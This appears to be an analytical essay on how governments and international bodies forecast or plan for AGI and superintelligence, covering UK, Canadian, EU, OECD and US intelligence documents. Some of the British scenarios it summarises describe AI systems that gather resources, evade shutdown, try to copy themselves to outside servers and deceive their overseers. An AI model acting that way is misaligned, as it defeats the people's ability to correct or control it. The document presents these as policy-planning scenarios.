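The office is right to worry that connected disruptions could create a "perfect storm", but the connection is not a reason to raise each disruption's own score. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI runs wild, and that the chance of crippling cyberattacks is 60 percent if it does and 20 percent if it does not. The overall chance of the cyberattacks is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40 percent. That figure already includes the effect of AI, and a careful respondent would have allowed for it when scoring the cyberattacks. The connection does raise the chance of getting both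 at once, which is 30 percent, compared with 20 percent if the two were unrelated.

The office didn't entirely trust the survey either, and picked out eight disruptions it thought deserved more attention than their scores suggested, including a world war and a civil war in the United States. It explained that people sometimes rate high-impact events as improbable because such events are hard to imagine or prepare for. None of the eight is about AI, although that argument applies very well to AGI.

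### A Canadian workshop on superintelligence

Canadian officials considered AGI directly at a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups.

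Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the think tank's summary, *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). It gives their opinions, and the Canadian government has not adopted it. They built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In these scenarios, "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.

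| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | about today's level, easier to control | promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | two or more controllable superintelligences | cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
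| Hyperpower | one controllable superintelligence | cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | one or more uncontrollable superintelligences | cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

In these futures, AI either falls short of AGI or goes on to superintelligence, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought that many AGI systems running in parallel could speed up AI research. If so, AGI would be a brief stage, and a planner who had considered only when it would arrive would have little time left to prepare for superintelligence. This depends on how much AI research would speed up, and the British scenarios for 2030 assumed a much smaller speedup.

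Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to highlight risks that governments had neglected, but they also made a few judgments about likelihood. They thought progress was unlikely to stall at its current pace, and wrote that AGI and superintelligence could arrive in "as little as 1–2 years". Because "could" makes this only an earliest date, and they gave no latest date, the document is at level 3. Its main recommendation is that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. This doesn't depend on a forecast, because the reason given is that being unprepared would be imprudent.

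### The European Commission president's date

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 came close to a forecast. As Negele and colleagues quote it, the Commission expected that "the next generation of frontier AI models" could bring a leap towards AGI, which it described as matching human capabilities on complex and varied tasks. A new generation of models usually takes a year or two, so the passage suggests rapid progress, though a leap towards AGI may still fall well short of it. The passage scores level 2 because it names and describes AGI without dating it.

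A month later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went further, telling the EU's annual budget conference that when the current budget was under negotiation, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

The EU negotiated that budget between 2018 and 2020, so the expected date moved 24 years closer in five to seven years. The old date was typical for its time, in line with the surveys that the British government cited in 2023. The new date, 2026, was earlier than almost any other official date.

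A group of scientists asked the Commission what the remark was based on. The Commission replied, but it has published no method for the date. Outsiders can't tell who "we" refers to, what evidence changed their minds, or whether anyone at the Commission had disagreed. A NISTEP median has many faults, but readers can find out how many people answered and what they were asked.

The remark is also hard to test. "Human reasoning" might mean solving mathematical problems, running a company or coping with an unfamiliar kitchen, and AI could approach human ability at one of these long before the others. "Approach" is also vague about how close AI must come.

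The statement reaches level 4 if "human reasoning" is taken to mean AGI. That rating is generous, because reasoning is only one of the abilities AGI would need. The example suited a budget conference, because the EU sets its budgets seven years at a time and the next one starts in 2028. A 24-year change in an expected date is a good argument for flexible spending, even if the new date is wrong.

### NATO and EU foresight, and how far ahead it looks

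NATO's science organisation published its *Science and Technology Trends* in 2020, 2023 and 2025, each time looking twenty years ahead. The 2025 edition treats the race for superiority in AI and quantum technology as one of its main trends. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a network of EU institutions, published *Global Trends to 2030* in 2019 and, in 2024, a successor that looks to 2040. The European Commission published its 2025 foresight report, on resilience, a few months after von der Leyen's speech.

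If European officials did expect human-like reasoning around 2050, the periods covered by the NATO and ESPAS reports all ended before the expected date. The reports could therefore have left out AGI without contradicting anyone, as the American authors could in 2017. That reason doesn't hold if the expected date is 2026, which falls within every one of these periods, including the one that ends in 2030. The length of a report's outlook doesn't determine its rating on the explicitness scale, because it shows only whether there was reason to discuss AGI.

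Negele and colleagues concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, with substantial uncertainty. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. Between July and November 2025, they reviewed about 300 publications and brought together expert surveys, forecasts from prediction platforms and mathematical models of AI progress. They also examined whether limits on computing power, data or better algorithms would make rapid progress implausible.

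That range would earn level 4 if it appeared in an official report. It would not earn level 5, because "plausible" gives no probability that AGI will arrive within the range, or at all. Negele and colleagues wanted to judge whether AGI was likely enough to arrive soon, and important enough, for Europe to plan for it, rather than to make a precise prediction. They decided that it was. They found that European governments had a limited understanding of progress in frontier AI, and recommended that the Commission's president order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The new report would examine how Europe could share in the economic gains without depending on foreign AI, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep peace between the powers that build AGI.

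## 2025 and 2026: the United States ends Global Trends

The next edition of *Global Trends* was due in 2025. It would have been the first since the release of ChatGPT, and so the US National Intelligence Council's first chance to revisit AGI, which it had mentioned in 2021 without giving a date. The Council's Strategic Futures Group had written a draft, but the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, rejected it. Gabbard abolished the group in August 2025.

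The intelligence agencies still publish their Annual Threat Assessment, but it mainly covers the next twelve months. Congress, the White House and two non-profit organisations have since produced documents relevant to advanced AI, though none of these replaces a public report on the next twenty years.

### Why Gabbard's office rejected the draft

Gabbard announced the decision as part of "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink her office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan said that the Strategic Futures Group had neglected its purpose and that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. It also said that Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional analytic standards in order to promote an agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

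Cost doesn't seem to have been the main reason. ODNI listed expected savings from four other bodies it was cutting back or merging, from $7 million a year for one centre to $40 million for the National Intelligence University, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group.

The directive that sets analytic standards requires analysts to work independently of political considerations, so a draft that advocated a policy would breach it. But the same rule protects analysts whose findings a president dislikes, and contradicting his priorities does not breach it. ODNI did not name the standard or quote a sentence from the draft, so outsiders can't check its claim that the draft broke analytic standards.

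Paul Pillar, a former member of the Council, replied in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, published in The National Interest. He wrote that the accusations sounded nonsensical to anyone who knew the earlier editions. In his view, little that the agencies produce is further removed from current policy debates, except answers to narrow technical questions such as the range of an artillery piece. The reports look fifteen to twenty years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions. Pillar credited them with raising the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

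This makes the charge surprising but doesn't disprove it, because Pillar's evidence comes from earlier editions and the dispute is about a new one. Long horizons also offer less protection from political disputes than he suggests. If analysts write that a warming climate will damage economies in 2045, their forecast has implications for today's energy policy, even if they recommend nothing. The 2021 edition was also politically contestable. The Federation of American Scientists had complained that its scenario about the revival of democracies contained undefended assumptions.

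The administration seems to have objected mainly to the report's treatment of climate change. According to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that this treatment had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its authors' professionalism "offensive and wrong".

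### AI in the draft, and the chances of a revival

The public case against the draft didn't involve AI, and SAN's account of the dispute doesn't mention it. Gabbard's office cancelled the edition, so the public can't tell whether the Strategic Futures Group still called the emergence of AGI "unclear".

The next edition might have discussed AGI, because the group would have watched two years of rapid progress in language models, and British science officials had already shown how to put AGI into official scenarios. But the 2021 edition drew on three years of research. If the group kept to a similar timetable, it began work before most people had used a language model. Britain's GST 7 was also begun that early, and its section on AI left AGI out.

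ODNI's *Reports & Publications 2026* (2026) lists no new edition. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the threat assessment that the agencies published in March. The production cycle is a better reason to expect a long gap. As SAN explained, staff prepare each edition over many months under one administration and release it early in the next. The next edition would therefore normally be due in early 2029, and someone would have to start work on it under the administration that abolished the group. If nobody does, and the four-year cycle holds, the next edition would be due in 2033, twelve years after the last one.

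The National Intelligence Council survived but lost its long-range staff. It moved to the main campus, took over functions from other offices, and coordinated the 2026 threat assessment. ODNI reported that Gabbard had also directed the agencies' research arm to work on near-term gaps, and not on "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

### AI in three threat assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment's treatment of AI changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. ODNI's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) described AI and biotechnology as "rapidly advancing" and predicted further breakthroughs where fields of science converged. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which compares the three editions, the agencies also wrote in 2024 that AI was "moving into its industrial age". They worried that AI could help China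 or Russia develop chemical weapons and new materials, and that authoritarian governments would use it for fake content and mass surveillance.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment is arranged by adversary, starting with drug cartels and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI appears in it as something an adversary owns. China was pursuing AI for smart cities, surveillance, health care, scientific research and "intelligent weapons". Pro-China groups had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to inflame American arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. This structure leaves no obvious place for a dangerous AI system that no adversary controls or that an American company built.

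The 2026 edition has a chapter on technology, with sections on AI and quantum computing. In that chapter, the U.S. Intelligence Community calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" that enables machines to "simulate" human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. It describes China as the most capable competitor and notes that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. It also expects AI to help analysts by generating "novel ideas and insights" from very large datasets.

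The table shows how the agencies expressed likelihood in some of their judgments.

| Edition | Judgment, shortened | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Converging fields of science and technology produce more major breakthroughs | probably |
| 2024 | Governments use intrusive technologies, including generative AI, to repress people abroad | likely |
| 2025 | China has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | almost certainly |
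| 2025 | China's military plans to use language models for deception, fake news and false identities | probably |
| 2026 | AI's impact on all industries increases in the coming years | none ("will") |
| 2026 | AI and quantum technologies open up new risks | none |

Most of the judgments with a likelihood term are about what governments intend or will do, which is what intelligence agencies are best placed to find out. Agencies can learn a government's plans from stolen documents, but no government document contains the date of AGI. The 2026 section on AI has no likelihood terms, although the agencies used "probably" and "almost certainly" freely elsewhere in the same document.

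That section contains the closest thing to a warning about advanced AI. After remarking on worldwide interest in generative AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community stressed the need to ensure that "humans maintain control of the machines" and of the uses of AI. It did not explain how people might lose control, of which machines, or when. It later listed uses of AI in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and added that these need careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Here, "autonomy" may mean only that a drone or a piece of software acts without a person's approval.

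Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that people must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is stronger than anything in the written assessment. She said at the start that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her own opinions. But she introduced most of her judgments, including the one that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly, with "the IC assesses", and she did not use those words for the sentence about control. The agencies may hold a stronger view than they printed, or someone may have sharpened the language for the hearing.

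Gabbard also said that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats. She cited an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. The written assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

The 2026 text doesn't refer to AGI, superintelligence, or machines that match people across most tasks, so it rates level 0 on the explicitness scale. The ratings for 2024 and 2025 are still undecided, although the 2025 chapter on China doesn't mention AGI when describing Beijing's AI ambitions.

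### Do the agencies think AI only magnifies old threats?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) argued that AI companies, their critics and the press all gain from exaggerating or dismissing the danger, and that the intelligence agencies give the most reasonable account. In his reading, the agencies believe that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quoted three lines from the 2026 assessment, the two on control and autonomy and one from the foreword on AI's "significant impact on national security", and called them the "sum total" of what the agencies had to say about AI's dangers.

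His argument has some force because, as he pointed out, the agencies sometimes exaggerate threats. An omission is more significant when it comes from people with a motive to warn than from people who prefer to reassure.

But two of his three quotations count against his conclusion. Propaganda, hacking and missiles all existed before AI, but the need to keep control of a machine that acts by itself is a new problem. The U.S. Intelligence Community also wrote more about AI than the three lines he quotes. At the start of the technology chapter, it wrote that AI and quantum technologies "open up new risks" that require serious analysis and mitigation "from the outset". It also described AI's role in targeting as a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare.

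However, the agencies never explain what the new risks are, and most of their concrete examples are of people doing familiar things faster. Klippenstein is therefore right that the document is mostly about AI magnifying existing risks, but he goes too far in treating this as the agencies' whole view, since they also mention new ones.

Klippenstein's other sources support him less well. The Department of Homeland Security assessment he cites as the most recent dates from September 2024. It lists disinformation, cybercrime, the radicalisation of extremists, the spread of chemical and biological knowledge, and attempts to break AI's safety controls or poison its training data. He dismisses the last of these as people tampering with AI, which is true, but tampering with a chatbot's safeguards only became possible once chatbots existed. He also quotes RAND, a think tank rather than an intelligence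 agency, which wrote that AI could cause chaos without superintelligence. That claim leaves open how likely superintelligence is.

At least one intelligence chief has used the kind of language that he attributes to the press. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of a British agency warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions. Her speech wasn't a coordinated assessment, and "potentially" doesn't give a probability, but her warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with access to secret intelligence see nothing new in AI.

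### What leaving out AGI implies

The short outlook is a weaker explanation for the absence of AGI than it first appears, because the U.S. Intelligence Community looks much further ahead on other subjects. It projects that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discusses whether Iran could build an intercontinental missile by then, and China's goals for 2049. The introduction allows for distant threats that early attention might head off, and many people would describe AGI that way.

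The section on quantum computing is a closer comparison. There the agencies discuss a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", which nobody has built and which would be powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banking, health and government records. They define it, explain what it would do, list the engineering problems in the way, and call the timeframe for the transition to quantum computing "unclear". They could have done the same for AGI on the previous page. Most of that paragraph would have been no more speculative than the quantum section, and it would have reached level 2.

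Quantum computers are an easier subject for analysts than AGI because the threat they pose is specific. Everyone can agree on what it means to break a given code, and governments can respond now by changing their encryption. AGI has no agreed test and no equivalent remedy. This difference may explain why quantum computers got a paragraph and AGI did not, even if the analysts made no judgment about which will arrive sooner.

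The agencies also deal mainly with foreign threats, and in the same assessment they describe the United States as the leader in AI innovation. If an American company is likely to build the first AGI, the most important evidence about it lies outside the agencies' usual work. They would have more to write if they thought China was close to building it.

Agencies can also leave out a subject for political reasons. Defense One noted that the 2026 report and hearing had almost nothing on AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence leaders had said much about in 2024. AI was still being used for these purposes. The day before the hearing, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". But the US government had by then closed or cut back its work against disinformation. If the agencies can drop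 a threat that is already happening, their omission of AGI doesn't necessarily mean they think it improbable.

The omission is only slight evidence that the agencies don't privately expect AGI in the 2030s, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that they do and that they don't. If they don't expect it, they would leave it out of a public one-year assessment perhaps 95 percent of the time. If they do, they might still leave it out 75 percent of the time, for the reasons above. Given the omission, the chance that they don't expect AGI rises from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75), or about 56 percent. A reader who gives more weight to the comparison with quantum computers might lower the 75 percent to 50, which gives about 66 percent. Stronger evidence would have to come from a long-range report.

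### Congress asks for imagination and for a forecast

On 31 August 2026 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence released a report on how well the United States had corrected the failures behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026), the committee warned that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster on a similar scale.

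Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, made the comparison as a witness. He reminded the committee that the 9/11 Commission had blamed a failure of imagination, because officials had not taken seriously a threat outside their "existing categories" or put together what different institutions knew. He said AI presents a similar kind of challenge "in its own way".

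His point applies well to AGI, which fits badly into a list of hostile states and terrorist groups, but the committee's own examples fit such a list easily. In a passage that International Business Times quotes, the committee wrote that AI tools let adversaries run cyber operations, produce propaganda and gather information quickly, at little cost and with little training. These uses are much closer to Klippenstein's magnified threats than to a danger outside existing categories. Buchanan's own recommendation, to keep investing in AI and deny China the same capabilities, was also familiar.

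The report is an official House document, but it was written by elected politicians and their staff and is not an intelligence estimate. Buchanan spoke only for himself. The report is also hard to reconcile with what had happened a year earlier. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission had argued that the government should make the exercise of imagination routine, even bureaucratic, and the Strategic Futures Group was a small bureaucracy with that job.

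In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered a study that is closer to a forecast. It told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials and officers by 1 April 2026. The act names AGI and requires the committee to study how the technologies that could lead to it are expected to develop over several time horizons. The committee must also assess what adversaries are doing and work out how the Pentagon should adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

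This is the nearest thing to an official successor to *Global Trends* on AGI, and it improves on the old series in one respect, because it has to cover AGI and *Global Trends* could leave it out. But the committee serves one department, which will also be a customer for the technology. And the trajectory that Congress asked for does not have to include a date. The one that the National Intelligence Council drew in 2021 gave none for AGI.

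### The survey of current and former officials

On 2 September, a few days after the House report, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Official documents had not given a number. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department.

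Officials answered the survey, but it is not an official one. It appears to be the survey that *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes as the first of its kind among national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Verman and Karlen work, ran that survey with the Future of Life Institute. Both are non-profit organisations. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, and is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The answers aren't necessarily wrong, but people who already worry about AI may be more willing to fill in such a questionnaire.

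"Dozens" is a count that doesn't show what share of the sample it represents. Forty people would be two thirds of a sample of 60 but a tenth of a sample of 400. The headline figure also has no time period, and "losing control" could mean anything from one system ignoring a shutdown command to the end of human government.

Under the agencies' own standard, a 10 percent chance counts as "very unlikely". An analyst who agreed with these officials could write that humans are very unlikely to lose control of AI, and most readers would find that reassuring, though few would board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. For risks of this size, a percentage is more informative than the approved phrase.

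If only AGI could escape human control, respondents who put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more must think AGI is at least that likely over the same period. This doesn't follow for respondents who had narrower systems in mind, such as autonomous weapons, as some may well have, given the group's extensive experience with the Defense Department.

### When all AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

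On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order changed the name but not the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. The term therefore covers everything that counted as AI before, including email filters.

The word has a much narrower meaning elsewhere. In the British and Canadian scenarios, it meant only AI that surpasses people. American officials now have to use almost the same word for systems that may be worse than people at nearly everything.

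The 2026 threat assessment came out in March, six months before the order. If the agencies follow the order in the 2027 edition, they could reprint this year's text with only the name changed and write that Super Intelligence is a defining technology for the 21st century. That would look like a major change of view, but the meaning would be the same. Anyone who searches American documents for "Super Intelligence" will have to read each passage to find out what it means there. The new name alone does not raise a document's score on the explicitness scale.

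Analysts who want to warn about machines that surpass people can no longer use the ordinary word for them without explaining that they don't mean it in the official sense. "Artificial general intelligence" may be the clearest term left, and Congress has already written it into law.

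## 2025 and 2026: British planning scenarios that include rapid take-off

Britain kept its long-range foresight staff, and on 15 June 2026 its government published five new scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest scenario, AI is a capable assistant that still needs supervision. In the fastest, it outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, runs critical systems and conceals goals of its own. The government hopes all departments will plan with the same five scenarios.

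### Who made the scenarios, and how

The Government Office for Science led the work, with staff from the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who had helped with the 2023 summit paper, and the economists Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle.

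The office kept its 2023 method of combining extreme outcomes for several uncertainties, but revised the evidence. It also separated job losses from adoption, because companies can use AI widely without dismissing many people. Each of the six resulting uncertainties has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends are the most extreme outcomes the office thought plausible for 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability therefore means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026.

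The UK government scored the scenarios as follows (5 for access means that many companies and countries compete and anyone can use the best models, and 5 for job losses means that AI mostly replaces workers):

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
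| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### What AI can do in 2030

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the least capable AI. Even so, it writes nearly all code, outperforms experts where a computer can check the answer, and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Progress slows after 2028 because chips, data and existing designs reach their limits in "Slow Burn" and because conflict disrupts the chip supply in "Open Frontier".

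The two slowest scenarios differ mainly in who has AI and how much freedom they give it. In "Slow Burn", organisations restrict what AI may do, and cyber defences mostly keep up with attacks. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best. Businesses adapt them cheaply, and criminals remove their safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Loss of control also occurs in the fastest scenario.

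In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of a remote worker's job, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In "Augmented Growth", law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, so unemployment is stable and wages rise. In "Transformation Economy", most firms automate many remote jobs from 2029, only half of the people they replace find new work, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Since AI has the same abilities in both scenarios, how employers choose to use it would matter more to an employment ministry than when AGI arrives.

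"Take-Off" begins when AI automates AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next one faster. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems, and Britain gets limited access several months later. The most advanced system has acquired goals during training that its developers did not intend. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the warnings because they are racing China and the system is good at deceiving them. The UK government wrote that, in the most extreme case, such a system could pose an existential threat.

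The Government Office for Science treated a self-improving superintelligence only as a "wildcard" in its 2023 scenarios, but by 2026 it had included rapid self-improvement in one of its five main scenarios.

### AGI in the glossary and in the scenarios

None of the five scenario narratives uses the term AGI. The glossary defines it as "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks". By that definition, three of the five scenarios contain AGI, because the AI in the two middle ones already matches an average person at most such tasks. Only "Take-Off" comes close to meeting the stricter definition in an annex, under which AGI can perform any cognitive task that a human can.

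The UK government described the middle level of capability as what AI would reach by 2030 if current trends continued. Combined with the glossary's looser definition of AGI, this implies that current trends lead to AGI by 2030, though the government did not draw that conclusion. In the annex it wrote that AGI could come before 2030 if existing techniques keep improving fast enough, or "significantly later" if they have fundamental limits. As in 2023, it advised policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold.

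The government's own evidence suggests that the middle scenarios do not exaggerate the trend. The government cites METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. These rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or about seven and a half doublings in 23 months. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, would take slightly less than four more doublings. At the slower pace that the government cites elsewhere, one doubling every seven months, models would get there in the spring of 2028. At the recent pace, they would get there in early 2027.

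The government rightly warns against reading too much into these figures. Software is unusually easy to check, an employer would not accept a 50 percent failure rate, and AI performance on messier office work could lag by years. But in the middle scenarios, it has until 2029 or 2030 to catch up.

The document reaches level 3 on the explicitness scale. It includes AGI in scenarios, if we apply its glossary, but the government calls no scenario more likely than another and says estimates of likelihood are "outside the scope". The link between current trends and AGI falls just short of level 4 because the government does not say whether it expects the trends to continue.

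### A skills programme in two futures

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the foreword that she wants the scenarios to become "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Without one, the education ministry could plan for a decade of slow AI progress while the Treasury plans for mass unemployment, and their policies might work against each other without anyone noticing. But every page carries a notice that the document is not a statement of government policy, so departments are free to ignore it.

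The UK government suggests three exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, ask how an unexpected shock would affect a policy, or stress-test the policy against each scenario. In the stress test, they ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now.

The government, for example, aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, according to *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Suppose the programme consists mostly of short courses on directing AI systems and checking their work.

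In "Slow Burn", the courses teach roughly the skills employers want. Many office workers manage several AI agents and check on them during the day, and employers pay more for judgment and oversight. But only a small proportion of firms have integrated AI successfully, so some people would learn to use tools that their employers restrict. A department might therefore run the courses with employers and give priority to junior staff in software, accountancy and customer service, who are the most likely to lose their jobs.

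In "Take-Off", the same courses lose most of their value soon after 2029. People formally approve major decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. The new jobs depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The department would wish it had trained more care workers and electricians, and it would need to support many people no course could help. Even manual training might not stay useful for a whole career, because the government thinks that in this scenario large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040.

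The exercise is useful even without probabilities. It exposes the programme's assumption that a person who understands AI can still improve its work. It also identifies spending that makes sense in both futures. Training for adult social care is one candidate, since the UK Government reported 122,000 vacancies there in 2025 and AI would fill few of them in either scenario. Finally, it gives officials signs to watch for, such as a collapse in entry-level hiring or staff overruling AI less and less often.

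### Dividing the budget

The stress test is less useful when the department has to divide its money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that £1 million spent on AI courses gets 300 people into better-paid work in "Slow Burn" but only 20 in "Take-Off", while the same amount spent on care training helps 100 people in "Slow Burn" and 200 in "Take-Off". If these are the only two possible futures and *p* is the chance of "Take-Off", the courses help 300 − 280*p* people on average and care training helps 100 + 100*p*. The next £1 million is therefore better spent on the courses if *p* is below about 53 percent, and on care training if it is above.

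The scenarios help officials estimate the four results, but not *p*. Officials could do without *p* by choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here is care training. But they would then choose care training whether the chance of "Take-Off" was one in two or one in a million, and few people would want to budget that way. Officials could also delay the decision, first fund whatever works in both futures, and wait for warning signs. This is often sensible, but the workforce changes in "Take-Off" are "large and sudden", so the signs might come too late to train anyone.

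In practice, departments may judge how likely the scenarios are without saying so. A UK government case study shows how the Department of Health and Social Care used them. The department assumed high AI capability because it saw the strategic question as "not whether advanced AI will exist" but how Britain would use it. It tested its policies against "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", extending each scenario further into the future, and left out the two slow ones. It then checked the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry.

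Leaving out the slow scenarios implies that they are unlikely or matter less. Either judgment may be right, but a health service that expects AI to relieve its staff is at serious risk if AI disappoints, and the department did not test that case. Another department could drop "Take-Off" as far-fetched. Their plans would then lack a common baseline, even though both drew on the same set of scenarios.

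### The risk analysis of July 2025

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is much less explicit about advanced AI, although the Government Office for Science also worked on it, with the Cabinet Office. It appeared three months after the Government Office for Science published its 2023 scenarios, one of which has a company announcing AGI. The chapter on AI concentrates on frontier models and cites the 2023 summit paper, which discussed AGI at length, but the chapter mentions neither AGI nor the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

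The UK Government discussed bias, poisoned training data, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, job losses and an arms race between states. It acknowledged that AI might advance faster than safety measures. It also thought frontier AI could lead businesses to combine people and AI more often than to automate jobs completely. The chapter is at level 0 on the explicitness scale.

Its chapter on skills already looks dated. In discussing longer-term uncertainties, the government suggested that software engineers might retrain as "AI Prompt Engineers" or "AI ethicists". Even the slowest of the government's scenarios eleven months later had AI writing nearly all code by 2030. The government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029.

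Uncontrolled AI is hard to place in the British division between chronic risks and the emergencies in the National Risk Register. In "Open Frontier", rogue systems shut down services, which would be an emergency, but the government treats AI as a chronic risk. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* does connect AI to some emergencies, such as cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In each case the danger comes from people misusing AI, not from AI acting against its operators' wishes.

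The UK Government also notes that its 2025 National Security Strategy highlights "serious and novel security risks" from AI. That phrase could cover AGI but is too general to count as a statement about it.

### The OECD's wider range

The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich democracies, published comparable scenarios four months before the British ones. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) considered only what AI might be able to do, not its effects on jobs, war or politics. They reviewed research, extended existing trends and interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The working paper does not give the OECD's official view.

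They rated AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The table shows three of these ratings and the length of software tasks that AI completes more than half the time in mid-2030.

| Scenario | Language | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence | Software task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days |
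| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | over a month |
| Variant: AGI | 5 | 5 | 5 | not given |
| Variant: superintelligence | above 5 | above 5 | 5 | not given |

The task lengths come from simple rules. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer, and if it accelerates, each takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

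The OECD's range is wider than the British one at both ends. In its lowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025, whereas AI improves substantially even in the British "Slow Burn" scenario. The OECD's highest scenario includes a superintelligence that surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

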